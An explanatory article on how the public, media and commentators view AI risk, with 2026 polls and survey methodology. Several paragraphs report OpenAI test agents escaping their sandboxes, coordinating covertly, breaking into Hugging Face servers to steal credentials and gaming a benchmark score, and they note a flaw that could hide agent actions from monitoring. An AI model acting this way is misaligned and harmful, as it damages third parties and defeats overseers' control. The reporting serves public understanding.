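# How the public, the media and commentators such as Joe Rogan see the risks of AI, including rule by AI

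## What is meant by AI risk, and how did it become a public subject?

Artificial intelligence (AI) means computer systems that do work otherwise requiring human thought, such as writing, programming or recognising faces. "AI risk" is a loose term for the harm these systems might do, from a wrong diagnosis to human extinction. For decades the subject interested novelists and a few researchers. Since late 2022, newspapers, podcasts, pollsters and heads of government have also taken it up. Not all of the public talk is fearful. Joe Rogan, who hosts one of the world's most widely heard podcasts, has said both that AI may displace humanity and that it should take over government.

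### Several dangers under one name

Misuse means people doing harm with a system that works as its makers intended, such as a fraudster who clones a voice or a terrorist who gets help with a pathogen. Accidents happen without anyone intending harm. In March 2018, a self-driving test car run by Uber killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, after its software failed to recognise her as a pedestrian. Job loss harms the workers the technology replaces, even though it does what its buyers paid for. Power can also become concentrated without any malfunction, when a few companies or one government control the best systems and gain a hold over everyone else.

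Loss of control means that AI systems act against their operators' wishes and the operators cannot reliably stop or correct them. Extinction could result from loss of control, but also from misuse, such as an engineered pandemic. Researchers use "existential risk" for the risk of either extinction or an outcome in which people survive but permanently lose control over humanity's future.

People who talk about AI risk often have only some of these in mind. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, names loss of control, cyberattacks and bioterrorism, and economic disruption. The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), backed by governments and companies and available on Government.nl, lists misuse and loss of control but not jobs. Someone who tells a pollster that AI is dangerous may be thinking of the threat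 to their income.

Loss of control is the most disputed risk. Researchers who fear it point out that developers train a system by rewarding results rather than writing out its aims, so it may learn to pursue something they never intended. They add that staying switched on, gaining access and avoiding correction are useful for almost any aim. Doubters reply that nothing in today's systems amounts to a wish to survive or rule, and that engineers will find and fix failures while they are small, as they did with aircraft.

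### From Hawking to the superintelligence statement

Alan Turing, one of the founders of computer science, said in a 1951 lecture that people should expect machines to take control at some stage. The idea stayed mostly in universities and science fiction until 2014, when the philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, a book about AI systems much more capable than the best humans at nearly all mental work. That October, Elon Musk said AI was probably humanity's biggest existential threat, and in December the physicist Stephen Hawking told the BBC that full artificial intelligence "could spell the end of the human race". Newspapers repeated both warnings at a time when few of their readers had used anything like such AI.

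That changed on 30 November 2022, when the San Francisco company OpenAI released ChatGPT, a program that answers typed questions in fluent prose. On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from powerful technologies, published an open letter asking every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Musk signed it, but no leading laboratory stopped. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, another non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. The chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all signed it, perhaps because it contained no demand to halt anything.

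In a January 2026 essay reported by SiliconANGLE (2026), Amodei argued that "doomerism" had peaked in 2023 and 2024 and that discussion had since shifted to AI's opportunities. He thought this shift was badly timed because he believed real danger was considerably closer in 2026 than in 2023. The Future of Life Institute had made another appeal in October 2025, signed by researchers and celebrities. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it.

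Amodei did not support the 2023 letter. He writes that a pause made little sense at the time because the models were too weak for anyone to learn much from them about controlling strong ones. He compares it to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He changed his mind about slowing down in the summer of 2026, and one of his two reasons was an incident at OpenAI.

### The Hugging Face break-in

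In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into software. The models ran as agents, programs that carry out long tasks by themselves. Each agent worked in a sandbox, a virtual computer that should have cut it off from the internet and from most other agents. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) is OpenAI's own account of what went wrong.

The sandboxes had one opening, an internal service from which agents could download software packages. During training runs in May, agents began leaving files there for one another and found a way to make the service send internet requests for them. One OpenAI team saw some of this in late May. When the service had an outage in early July, the staff who dealt with it did not grasp its significance. They rebuilt the service, which happened to delete the files the agents had left for one another, and the tests resumed.

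By 8 July the agents had a new board. On 10 July one of them found login credentials for Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, exposed on the internet. Over the next two days agents exploited previously unknown flaws to run their own commands on Hugging Face's servers, where they collected more credentials. They then turned back to OpenAI's network and gained administrator access to a research cluster. Hugging Face announced an intrusion on 16 July, and a security alert on 19 July made OpenAI aware of the agents' activity. OpenAI connected the two on 20 July and admitted its part the next day.

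The agents did all this for a test score. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that came up on the message board were from that group. Most of the agents had already got the answer they needed by cheating, but had read online that the grading program also checked the method. OpenAI's version of the grader didn't check it, so the agents gained nothing by breaking into another company's servers.

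In late July, Fortune (2026) reported a fairly mild interpretation. A Hugging Face employee said that the agent "wasn't trying to break things", and the models may not even have treated the work as cheating. The logs that OpenAI released a month later make that interpretation harder to defend. One agent wrote in its reasoning that the attack was "arguably unauthorized", then weighed that against the goal. Another agent had paused over a similar doubt when a fellow agent posted "GO" and a six-minute deadline.

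The episode is good evidence for the first half of the argument about loss of control and weaker evidence for the second. Systems that OpenAI had rewarded for results went after a result nobody wanted, and the clean-up in early July held them back for only a few days. But they left traces everywhere and got in each other's way, and OpenAI could shut the tests down once it understood what was happening. OpenAI had also run the tests with reduced safeguards. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, the newsletter writer Alberto mentions plain industry negligence as an alternative to uncontrollable technology, and negligence explains a good deal. OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot".

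METR and Redwood Research, two outside organisations that study dangerous behaviour in AI systems, published a 91-page analysis on 26 August. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI had asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July, so the account of May and June relies largely on what OpenAI itself has said.

### From the employees' letter to the Paris declaration

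On 28 July, a week after OpenAI's admission, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". The programmer and blogger Willison (2026) reports 1,324 signatures, including that of OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The signers wanted the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that ever becomes necessary, as Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, but they did not ask for an immediate pause. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was moving towards a similar position. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), he said that the break-in was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and that it had forced the company to pause training.

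Amodei published his essay on 12 September, shortly after Jacob Coxon, a researcher at his company, resigned with a public warning. Amodei's other reason for slowing down was that AI systems had begun to do much of the work of building their successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement, which could advance faster than people could understand the results. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a swarm like OpenAI's, but more capable, could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers. He offers no calculation for this forecast. His plan, which he said would slow development without halting it, had three steps: outside evaluators in each company with the same access as employees, then common limits among companies in democratic countries, then an attempt at agreement with authoritarian governments.

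Altman agreed and promised to admit such evaluators too. Musk endorsed the call but expected research to continue, with companies at most withholding new capabilities from the public, as Outlook India reported in *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. President Trump, however, rejected a slowdown, and the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times* described the proposal as an attempt to hold back China's AI, Alberto writes.

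On 25 September OpenAI stopped training its latest models for the second time in three months. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, noted that the decision came hours after the company disclosed that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal websites over the summer. Reuters later attributed the decision instead to a research model that had used a configuration error to reach the internet in September. Trump responded that the country would not be "putting on brakes" while it led China.

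Four days later he nevertheless signed an accord at the White House with the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and with OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman. ANI's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes the document at length. Each company promises to monitor its models for dangerous abilities and unintended hacking, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an independent auditor, and put a board committee in charge of the whole process. None of these four measures limits how fast a company may develop new models, and the accord is voluntary, as Mascellino (2026) points out in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

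OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, six days after announcing its second pause, but told the public only on 23 October, according to *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times. By then it had informed more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents. METR and Redwood had also found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had repaired the flaws affecting its safeguards, but the two evaluators had not verified this.

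In November, discussion moved from pledges towards law. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed legislation that would include speed limits on recursive self-improvement, but still called a full stop infeasible and undesirable. On 9 November, nine governments, including France, Japan and the United Kingdom, signed the Paris declaration with nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The developers promised, among other things, to keep the means to shut down their models, even during training. The United States, China, Google, Meta and xAI are not among the signatories.

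### Frames, salience and how to read a poll

A frame is the angle from which someone tells a story, such as progress, danger, a race or scandal, and it suggests what matters and who is responsible. Reports on the employees' letter show how much framing can vary. Nolan reported that the signers were asking for tools to use if necessary. CNN's *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) said they were urging the government to slow development down. When Trump answers a question about rogue agents by talking about China, he replaces a danger frame with a race frame.

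On the day of the accord, Trump also ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence", a change meant to improve the technology's public reputation, according to Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*. The order covers today's ordinary systems as well, but researchers still reserve "superintelligence" for machines far beyond human ability, so the word now has two very different meanings in American public debate.

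Salience is the weight people give an issue relative to other issues. In a Quinnipiac University poll cited by the Hindustan Times, 71% preferred stricter guardrails on AI. Because respondents were asked about AI, that figure doesn't show how many would have raised the subject unprompted or would vote on it. Pollsters need different questions to measure that.

Who answers a poll matters as much as what the pollster asks. In a probability sample, every member of the population has a known chance of selection. The pollster might, for example, draw home addresses at random. A volunteer panel consists of people who signed up, often for small payments, and the pollster weights their answers so that the group resembles the population in characteristics such as age and education. Weighting cannot correct for people who click carelessly. In a 2022 test by the Pew Research Center, 12% of the under-30s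 in a volunteer sample said they were licensed to operate a nuclear submarine. Careless answers have a limited effect on the measured support for a view that half the country holds, but they can account for most of the apparent support for a rare one.

The margin of error covers only the chance variation in who is sampled. For a share *p* among *n* people chosen at random, it is about 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) at the usual 95% confidence level. With 1,000 respondents and an even split, the margin is 3.1 percentage points. If the pollster repeated the poll many times, about 95 samples in 100 would fall within 3.1 points of the true figure. The margin on a change between two such polls is larger, about 4.4 points, so a rise in worry from 50% to 53% may be due to chance.

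A poll with many respondents can still have a bad sample. Before the renaming, Trump asked his followers on Truth Social, his social network, to choose between "super intelligence" and "superior intelligence". More than 50,000 responded and 65% chose "super intelligence", according to TechCentral.ie's *Trump signs executive order banning the term 'AI' in favour of 'SI'*. The margin-of-error formula would give a margin of less than half a percentage point, but the result reveals almost nothing about Americans in general because the respondents were self-selected followers of one politician.

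Polls also cannot show what caused an opinion. People who listen to alarming podcasts may be more worried because of the podcasts, or may listen because they were already worried. To separate cause from effect, researchers can run a survey experiment, in which they show randomly chosen groups different messages, such as a warning about extinction or a text on an unrelated subject, and compare their later answers. Because the groups were chosen at random, a difference larger than the margin of error is very probably an effect of the message. In most such studies, people have no choice about reading the text and are questioned within minutes, so the measured effect may be larger than the effect of the same warning in ordinary life.

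## How worried is the public, and about what?

Most Americans are uneasy about AI and want its development to slow down. Between a quarter and a third see human extinction as a serious prospect, but very few Americans rank AI among the issues that decide their vote. These findings come mainly from American polls conducted in 2026, and the percentages depend heavily on how pollsters phrased the question.

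### Five polls from March to October

| Poll | Fieldwork in 2026 | Respondents | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac | 19–23 March | 1,397 adults, random telephone numbers | ±3.3 points |
| CBS/YouGov | 16–18 September | 2,051 adults, weighted online panel | ±2.5 points |
| Reuters/Ipsos | four days to 20 September | 1,277 adults, online | ±3 points |
| AP-NORC | 24–28 September | 2,140 adults, probability panel | ±2.9 points |
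| ABC/Washington Post/Ipsos | 9–13 October | 2,545 adults, probability panel | ±2 points |

In Quinnipiac University's survey *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 38% of respondents were very concerned about AI and 42% were somewhat concerned, while 35% were very or somewhat excited about it. In their day-to-day lives, 55% expected AI to do more harm than good and 34% expected the reverse. Respondents were more pessimistic about education (64% to 27%) and almost evenly split on health care (45% to 43%).

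Ipsos asked about AI's effect on society in two polls in the autumn and got very different results. In the September poll for Reuters, 39% thought AI was having a negative impact and 11% a positive one, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. The other half were unsure or gave no answer. In the October poll for ABC News and The Washington Post, 57% called AI bad for society and 42% called it good, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*.

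The favourable share was probably higher in the October poll (42%) than in September (11%) because nearly everyone in October picked a side, whereas half of the September respondents did not. Three weeks of mostly alarming news can hardly have caused the increase. People with firm views seem to be mostly negative, and the undecided lean towards "good" more often than "bad" when they have to choose.

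In a poll by AP-NORC, a polling centre run by the Associated Press and the research institute NORC, 64% of respondents thought AI was developing too fast, 27% thought the pace was about right and 8% thought it was too slow, Boston 25 News reported. About eight in ten wanted the government to give priority to keeping AI under human control, and as many wanted it to protect workers, according to *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026).

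Most respondents to a CBS News/YouGov poll worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and even more of them worried that people would use the models to harm others (CBS News, *Will AI harm humans?*, 2026). Very few wanted to stop AI altogether, partly because most thought the country had to compete with China.

### Which dangers come first

The ABC poll gives the most direct ranking of dangers, because Ipsos asked about five of them in the same way. The table shows the share of adults who saw a "high risk" of each.

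| Danger | All | Democrats | Independents | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI hacking secure computer systems | 73% | majority | majority | majority |
| Loss of many jobs | 65% | majority | majority | majority |
| People unable to make their own decisions without AI | 62% | 68% | 63% | 55% |
| More economic inequality | 54% | 66% | 57% | 36% |
| Human extinction | 33% | 40% | 34% | 24% |

Hacking may rank first because of the summer's events. By October, Americans had been hearing for three months about OpenAI's agents breaking into Hugging Face, and in the September Reuters/Ipsos poll 69% had followed the news that AI companies were calling for a slowdown. Hacking was also the only listed danger that had already happened in the form the question describes.

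Which worry ranks first can depend on what a poll lists. In an April Fox News poll of 1,001 registered voters, 63% thought AI hurt privacy and 13% thought it helped, the worst result for any item (Balara, 2026, *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks*). Job creation was next, at 56% to 21%. The ABC list of dangers did not include privacy, so we don't know where it would have ranked there.

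People worry more about AI's effect on jobs nationally than about losing their own. In the Quinnipiac poll, 70% expected AI to reduce the number of job opportunities, but only 30% of employed people were concerned that it might make their own job obsolete, and 48% were not concerned at all. More people worry when the question includes their household. In a June Reuters/Ipsos poll, 53% were worried that AI could put them or someone in their household out of work, according to Reuters' *Half of Americans fear AI could put someone in their household out* (2026).

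The answers about benefits are a reason not to treat any of these figures as careful estimates. In the ABC poll, only 34% saw a "big chance" that AI would make everyday tasks easier, almost exactly the share who saw a high risk of extinction. Yet in a Quinnipiac poll in March, 51% said they used AI tools to research topics they were curious about, presumably because the tools made the research easier. Some of those who chose "high risk" but not "big chance" were probably expressing a general dislike of AI rather than judging each outcome separately.

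### Is it one-third or two-thirds who fear for humanity?

In the same month that 33% of adults saw a high risk of extinction, a Reuters/Ipsos poll found that 62% of registered voters said AI could get out of control and put humanity's future at risk. Both figures can be right, but someone could quote the 62% to show that the public is terrified or the 33% to show that it is fairly calm.

Most of the gap comes from the word "could". If respondents have a rough probability of disaster in mind, they will agree that AI *could* endanger humanity when that probability is clearly above zero, but will call disaster *likely* only when it is above about one half. Someone who puts the chance at 10% can therefore consistently agree with the first statement and reject the second.

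"High risk" is harder to translate into a probability because people may also consider the size of the loss. Most people would call a flight with a 10% chance of crashing high-risk, even though it would probably land. Evan Hubinger, a scientist at Anthropic, has put the chance of AI wiping out humanity within the next decade at more than 10%. Someone who shared that estimate could choose "high risk" and still think humanity would probably survive.

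The two polls also described different outcomes. A risk to humanity's future covers more than extinction, and "get out of control" can describe events well short of a catastrophe. A respondent who had read about the Hugging Face break-in might reasonably think that AI had already got out of control once.

The choice of answer options also affects the results. In May 2023 Reuters/Ipsos asked 4,415 adults whether AI could threaten civilisation, and 61% agreed, 22% disagreed and 17% were unsure, according to Tech Newsday's *Over two-thirds of Americans wary of AI threats* (2023). Agree-or-disagree questions tend to inflate agreement, because some people agree with almost any statement that sounds reasonable. They also combine mild and strong agreement in one total. Tech Newsday reported that only 32% of evangelical Christians and 24% of everyone else strongly agreed. The overall share who strongly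 agreed in 2023 was therefore between 24% and 32%, close to the share who chose "high risk" in 2026.

A graded scale lets people say that something is possible but not probable, and the ABC poll's questions on benefits suggest how many may hold that view. Asked whether AI would make people more productive, 20% saw a big chance and 38% saw little or no chance, so about four in ten were in between or gave no answer. If a similar share were in between on the extinction question, a large part of the other 67% would not have dismissed the danger.

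The difference between adults and registered voters explains very little. About two-thirds of American adults are registered, so even if every unregistered adult had rejected the Reuters/Ipsos statement, agreement among all adults would be about 0.67 × 62%, or 41%, still well above 33%. A better check is a poll of registered voters from the early summer, in which 27% thought it *likely* that humanity would go extinct because of AI (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). Among registered voters alone, the share therefore ranges from 27% to 62% depending on the wording.

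The same thing happens with milder feelings. In Quinnipiac's poll, 80% of respondents placed themselves on the concerned half of a scale. About a week later, YouGov (2026) asked 1,099 adult citizens to tick any words on a list that described how they felt about advances in AI. Only 47% ticked "concerned", while 54% ticked "cautious". People have to take a position on concern when they are given a scale, but they can skip a word on a list if it fits only loosely.

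Polls suggest that somewhat under a third of Americans consider the danger of extinction from AI serious, and perhaps another third do not rule it out.

### What has moved since 2023

Quinnipiac asked several of its questions in both April 2025 and March 2026, and most of the answers became more pessimistic. The share expecting AI to do more harm than good rose from 44% to 55% for daily life and from 54% to 64% for education. The share expecting fewer jobs rose from 56% to 70%. If the 2025 poll had a similar margin of error to the 2026 one, the margin on a change is about 4.7 points, so chance cannot plausibly explain any of these rises. The share who thought the government was doing too little to regulate AI rose from 69% to 74%, only slightly more than that margin.

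The 11-point rise in expected harm came mainly from a drop in the share with no opinion, which fell 7 points, from 18% to 11%. The share expecting more good fell 4 points, from 38% to 34%. The proportion who had used AI to research a topic rose from 37% to 51%. Trust in the information it produced stayed about the same, with 76% trusting it only some of the time or hardly ever.

A yearly survey by Gallup and Bentley University similarly found that attitudes toward AI improved for two years, then cooled in 2026, especially among young adults (Gallup, 2026).

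Fear for humanity, by contrast, was already at 61% in May 2023, six months after the release of ChatGPT, according to Reuters' *AI threatens humanity’s future, 61% of Americans say* (2023). Reuters/Ipsos found about the same level in October 2026 as in August 2025, despite the Hugging Face break-in, two pauses in training at OpenAI and public warnings from the heads of the largest laboratories in between. Some of the people most open to the idea may have accepted it early. A question about what AI "could" do would also miss a rise in someone's estimate of the risk from 5% to 20%, because that person would have agreed both times.

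Reuters/Ipsos reported in September that 39% of respondents saw AI as having a negative impact on society, the highest share since it began asking in March. The figure had been 36% in August, and a rise that small could be chance.

Comparing different pollsters is riskier still. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) found that 63% held that view in February. Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026) reported 71% in an Economist/YouGov poll in the spring, and AP-NORC found 64% in late September. But Pew offered "not sure" as an answer and 16% chose it, whereas almost everyone in the AP-NORC poll chose one of the three speeds. Differences like this are large enough to hide a real change or create a false one, so these figures are not good evidence that alarm peaked in May and subsided after the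 break-in.

### Age, party and sex

Young Americans use AI more than older Americans do, but in several polls they also view it more negatively. In the ABC poll, 65% of adults under 30 called AI bad for society, compared with 59% of those aged 30 to 39 and 53% of those aged 40 or over. In the AP-NORC poll, 70% of adults under 30 thought AI was developing too fast, compared with 60% of those aged 60 and over, according to *Poll Finds 64 Percent Of Americans Say AI Is Developing Too Fast* (Pointer, 2026).

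The age gap is wider on employment. Quinnipiac found that 81% of its Generation Z respondents (born between 1997 and 2008) expected AI to reduce job opportunities, compared with 57% of the oldest group (born before 1946). People at the start of a career have more to lose, and they may have read that entry-level jobs will be the first to go.

Younger and older people are almost equally worried about AI in general. In the same poll, 78% of Generation Z and 82% of baby boomers were very or somewhat concerned, and equal or nearly equal majorities of both groups expected AI to do more harm than good in their lives. CBS News found in its September poll that views were not closely related to age. A Fox News poll of registered voters found that people over 65 were more likely than those under 30 to say that the use of AI was moving too fast. Timing may explain part of the disagreement between polls,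 since Gallup found that young adults' views worsened most in 2026, and earlier polls would have found them more positive. Young people are therefore more negative than older people about AI's effect on society and on jobs, but they are not more worried in every respect.

Party differences have reversed. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll of May 2023, 70% of people who had voted for Trump in 2020 saw AI as a possible threat to humanity, against 60% of Biden's voters. By October 2026, 40% of Democrats saw a high risk of extinction, against 24% of Republicans. The questions were worded differently, so the size of the shift is uncertain, but wording alone doesn't easily explain the reversal.

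Trump's position is the most obvious possible cause. He now runs the government that would have to regulate AI, and he has called warnings about AI a "hoax". In the ABC poll, 80% of Republicans who identify with his movement approved of his handling of AI, compared with 49% of other Republicans. Even so, the parties are closer on AI than on most political subjects. In the AP-NORC poll, 54% of Republicans and 76% of Democrats thought AI was developing too fast. In the ABC poll, 49% of respondents trusted neither party to handle AI.

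Women are more worried than men. In the Quinnipiac poll, 44% of women and 32% of men were very concerned, and 61% of women expected AI to do more harm than good in daily life, against 49% of men. Half of those who felt they knew a great deal about AI were very concerned, compared with 31% of those who felt they knew hardly anything, so ignorance does not seem to be the main source of worry. However, respondents rated their own knowledge.

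### How much AI matters at the ballot box

The early-summer poll that Jain describes is unusual because it asked the same people whether they thought AI was likely to cause extinction and which issues mattered most to them. The Argument, an American magazine, surveyed 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June. It found that 27% thought extinction likely, but only 6% listed AI as one of their top two issues. A quarter of all the voters surveyed thought extinction likely and did not list AI.

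That leaves about 2% of voters who both expected extinction and gave AI priority. Most of the 6% who cared about AI as a political issue must therefore have been thinking of something else, possibly jobs. Rounding makes a remainder this small unreliable, but its order of magnitude is clear.

Jain's title attributes the result to people not caring, but other explanations also fit. Some respondents may say "likely" to express hostility, without believing it the way they believe rents are high. Others may imagine extinction as centuries away. Rethink Priorities (2023), a research organisation, asked separately about extinction within 10 years and within 50 in an April 2023 poll, and the answers would help to settle that point. Voters who do expect extinction may also see no candidate who could prevent it.

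Polls before the congressional elections of 3 November 2026 had similar results. *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm*, a Gallup article (Saad, 2026), reports that the economy, health care and the war with Iran were voters' top priorities. AP-NORC respondents placed the economy and living costs well ahead of AI, according to *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (EconoTimes, 2026).

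Polls of people who voted appear to disagree about how much AI mattered to them. *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026) reports that Cygnal, a Republican polling firm, found AI at the bottom of the list of what drove people's votes, with 1%. *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections* (The Free Press Journal) cites an NBC exit poll in which 56% called AI and data centres (the large buildings full of computers on which AI runs) a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (CBS News, 2026) reports that they were a major factor for over half of voters. The American networks have long shared one exit poll, so the NBC and CBS figures are probably a single piece of evidence.

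Cygnal let voters put only one issue first, even if they cared about prices, Iran and data centres. The exit pollsters asked about AI and data centres separately from other issues, so voters could call any number of issues major. Mediafax's *Americanii s-au întors împotriva lui Trump* reports that in the Associated Press's own poll of voters, about four in ten named the economy as the country's most important issue and about three in ten named the state of democracy, which left at most about three in ten to name anything else.

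Voters were far more decided when they voted on local projects. The side opposing development won 40 of the 41 local measures connected with data centres. Mills counts 27 approved restrictions or statements of opposition and 13 rejected proposals that would have helped construction. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters turned down an extra review of such projects. Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford, saw little difference between Democratic and Republican areas in these results.

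Those votes were not all about AI risk. Quinnipiac gave opponents of a local data centre three possible reasons, none of them about AI itself, and 72% accepted electricity costs, 64% water use and 41% noise. In August a team of survey researchers instead let 1,000 adults explain their opposition in their own words. According to The Conversation's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026), 28% mentioned the environment, 15% their quality of life, 13% a broad distrust of AI and its industry, and only 10% the cost of utilities. The gap between 72% and 10% on costs again shows how much question design matters, since people readily accept a reason they would not have volunteered. The open-ended answers also suggest that fear of AI played a real but minor part.

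The same researchers argue that the issue helped the Democrats, who won control of Congress. Of those opposed to data centres, 48% intended to vote for the Democratic candidate for the House of Representatives and 25% for the Republican, and a link remained after the researchers controlled for party, ideology and demographics. But people who already disliked Trump may have turned against data centres because he praised them, and a single survey cannot show which view came first. Democrats who had campaigned partly on a moratorium won the governorships of Texas and Georgia, but six in ten voters disapproved of the president that year.

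Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns, told Newsweek that voters felt the world was speeding up and slipping out of their control, rather than being angry about one specific thing AI had done. That fits the polls fairly well. They show a broad unease about AI, though few people would call it their main concern. A planned building on the edge of town can still lead people to act on that unease when they vote.

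### Other countries

Americans are among the people most worried about AI. *How People Around the World View AI* (2025), a Pew Research Center survey of 25 countries, found that a median of 34% of adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, while 16% were more excited than concerned and 42% felt both equally. The United States and Italy had the largest concerned shares, at 50% each. South Korea had the smallest, at 16%, although its people use some of the most advanced technology in the world. In many of the countries, younger adults were more excited than older ones, so the pessimism of young Americans in 2026 is not shared by young people everywhere.

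A country's wealth seems to matter more for trust in AI than its people's familiarity with computers does. Nicole Gillespie and colleagues at the University of Melbourne, working with the consultancy KPMG, surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries for *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (2025). In emerging economies 57% were willing to trust AI systems, compared with 39% in advanced ones. This may be because people in countries with too few doctors or teachers compare AI with having no help, while people in rich countries compare it with professionals they already have.

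Sampling may explain part of this contrast. Online panels in poorer countries over-represent city dwellers and graduates, who tend to like AI better. Pew avoids some of this problem by interviewing people face to face or by telephone in many places.

Large international surveys also include more questions about products than about catastrophe. In its yearly AI Monitor, Ipsos (2026) found that 54% of respondents in the countries surveyed thought AI products and services had profoundly changed their daily lives in the past three to five years, and 66% expected them to do so in the next three to five. About half (49%) thought the benefits for society outweighed the environmental costs. People who expect profound change may welcome it or dread it, so these answers do not show whether the American fear of extinction is typical.

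### What AI researchers think

The largest survey of AI researchers is *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), by Katja Grace and colleagues. In autumn 2023 they questioned 2,778 people who had published in leading AI conferences and journals. The median respondent gave a 5% chance that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power for humanity. Depending on the question's wording, 38% to 51% of respondents put the chance at 10% or more.

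Experts are as sensitive to wording as everyone else. Grace and colleagues asked another randomly chosen group for the probability that *human inability to control* advanced AI would cause the same outcome. Loss of control is only one way AI could cause that outcome, so it cannot be more probable than the outcome itself, yet this group's median was higher, at 10%. Naming a mechanism apparently made the disaster easier to imagine. Only about 15% of those invited took part, and the fieldwork predates the events of 2026, so the survey is a poor guide to what researchers believe now.

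The public and the researchers may be closer on extinction than the headlines suggest. Most of these researchers would have to agree that AI *could* threaten humanity's future, as 62% of American voters do, and most people in both groups would deny that extinction is likely. They disagree about the benefits. In the Grace survey, 68% of researchers thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones, whereas 57% of Americans in the ABC poll thought AI was already bad for society.

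Pew measured the gap between experts and the public in *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025), using surveys from 2024. Of the 1,013 U.S.-based experts, 56% expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of the public. On employment, 64% of the public expected fewer jobs, compared with 39% of the experts. Experts know more about what AI systems can do, but knowing how a model works does not help much in predicting whom an employer will lay off. Experts also have better-paid and safer jobs than most of the people who fear for theirs.

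## How do news organisations report the danger?

Few people have seen an AI system break into a company's servers, so they learn about such dangers mostly from the news. Between 2022 and 2024, English-language stories about harm from AI covered economic damage and deliberate misuse more often than systems that fail or escape control. In September 2026, one researcher's resignation led to headlines about extinction around the world. Outlets used the same few posts but gave readers very different impressions of what he had claimed.

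### How researchers count coverage

A content analysis is a systematic count of what news articles contain. Researchers choose outlets and dates, search an archive for terms such as "artificial intelligence", and write rules for sorting what they find. To count risks, they make a list of them and record which ones each article mentions. Identifying frames takes more judgement, because an article can use a race frame without containing the word "race". Coders therefore answer set questions, such as whether the article presents AI mainly as a contest between countries.

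Two people usually code some of the same articles, which shows whether the rules give consistent results. Simple agreement is misleading for rare subjects. Suppose each coder marks 10% of articles as being about extinction. Even if they marked them at random, they would agree on 82% of articles (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), nearly always because both had said no. A statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

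κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Coders who agreed on 90% of these articles would have a kappa of (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.44, which most researchers would consider too low.

Language models can now sort tens of thousands of articles. To check a model's decisions, researchers compare them with a sample coded by people, often using the F1 score, which combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of the articles the model put in a category that belong there. Recall is the share of the articles belonging in that category that the model found. F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), and a perfect score is 1. A model with a precision of 0.9 and a recall of 0.6 scores 0.72, because the formula gives more weight to the lower figure.

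Neither method shows how much a story mattered, because a front-page report and an item that hardly anyone opens both count once unless researchers weight them by audience. An article that ridicules the fear of extinction can fall in the same category as one that expresses it. A news agency's report may appear on hundreds of sites, and researchers have to decide whether to count it as one story or hundreds. Most counts also leave out podcasts, television and social media.

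### What the press covered from 2022 to 2024

Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, used a language model to compare coverage in six countries. They searched GDELT, a database of online news, for English-language articles from January 2022 to October 2024 that contained any of 40 AI-related keywords, and found 921,057 links. Of these, 178,172 were to outlets on a curated list of news sites, but they could download only 31,252 articles. Many of the others had disappeared or were behind paywalls, so the sample favours free news.

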